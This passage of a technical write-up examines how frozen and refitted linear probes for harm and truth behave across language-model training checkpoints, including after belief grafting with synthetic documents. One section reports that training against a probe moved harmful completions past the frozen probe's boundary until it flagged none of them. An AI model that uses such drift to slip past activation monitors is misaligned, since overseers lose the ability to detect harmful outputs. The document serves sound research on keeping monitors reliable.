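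The AUROC was close to its ceiling from the start of training, before the model had learned anything. A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different vocabularies. Paraphrasing the test prompts lowered some of the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score started near chance and rose with training, as expected, only when the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones but changed the content. A team that used the original prompts would have seen a flat score and could not have told when the model began to represent harm.

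Frozen directions showed the same effect. The direction from the random starting weights scored poorly on early checkpoints and well on late ones, probably because the later activations separated the telltale words more cleanly. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but were less accurate after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on nearly all later checkpoints, including the post-trained ones.

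The cosines between checkpoints fell into three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The largest change came between the base model and the first fine-tuned version. All seven harm directions turned at about the same times, and the average activation of the harmless prompts moved in step with that of the harmful ones. This suggests a general reorganisation of the activations rather than a change in how the model represents harm. The control directions gave a similar result under distillation.

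With random labels, the AUROC averaged 0.51 over 20 repetitions, but at later checkpoints individual repetitions were far above or below that. A chance level based only on the average would not have reflected this spread.

Probes that forecast a model's task performance can remain useful for about as long. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that one such probe, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo's pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The AUROC of another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so how long a probe remains useful depends on the type of probe as well as the model.

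### Probe drift under belief grafting

Nutter and colleagues used a frozen probe to look for side effects of their synthetic documents. They fitted a truth probe on the unmodified post-trained model, using statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, and applied it to the fine-tuned models. They tested whether it could distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, and real entities, such as Marie Curie, from fictional ones, such as Sherlock Holmes and names they had made up. The table gives AUROC averaged over four trained behaviours.

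| Model | True or false, plain text | True or false, chat format | Real or unreal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

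The perfect scores for the unmodified models overstate the probe's accuracy, which fell to 0.95 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama on kinds of statement left out of its training. The test on ordinary statements is still a valuable control. In the directly trained Qwen model, the probe still ranked those statements well while its score on entities fell from 0.84 to 0.65, so a general failure of the probe can't explain most of the loss. Nutter and colleagues didn't refit the probe, so the table doesn't show whether the distinction between real and unreal entities had weakened or moved to another direction.

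The average scores are harder to interpret than the rankings. Direct training mainly changed the frozen probe's scores for real entities, whose average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. The model's answers to questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" changed mainly for made-up entities, which rose from 6% to 60%, while real ones stayed above 90%. A shift of all the activations along the probe's weights would lower both groups' probe scores, which could explain part of this disagreement.

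### When to freeze and when to refit

A frozen probe is the right tool for following a trend because it measures every checkpoint the same way. In Jayabahu's game, one frozen probe gave steady scores across prompts, while scores from refitted probes ranged from nearly perfect to reversed. A frozen probe also needs no new training labels.

Refitting instead tests whether a linear probe can still find the information at all. Refitted probes also usually detect slightly better than frozen ones. On XSTest, Tsatsos's refitted probes beat the frozen ones by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench the gain reached 0.06, but for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B the refitted probe scored 0.735 and the frozen one 0.763. A refitted probe can learn features of its training prompts that don't carry over to other prompts.

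Refitting the probe is essential when developers have used it during training, for example by penalising the model whenever the probe fires. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes harmful completions moving across a frozen probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them, although a newly fitted probe would have separated them from harmless ones.

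If a team reports both scores on the same labelled test set, the pair narrows down what happened:

| Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The old direction still works |
| Low | High | The information is there, but the old weights no longer read it |
| Low | Low | A linear probe can't find it at this layer, or the labels no longer fit the new model |
| High | Low | The refit had too little data or learned an accidental feature |

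A reversed probe, with a frozen AUROC near 0, also belongs in the second row. The old threshold can fail even when the frozen AUROC is high, as it did on the distilled models, where false alarms rose. In that case, the repair that takes the least work is to keep w, run the new model on benign prompts like those the monitor will see, and choose a new threshold from their scores.
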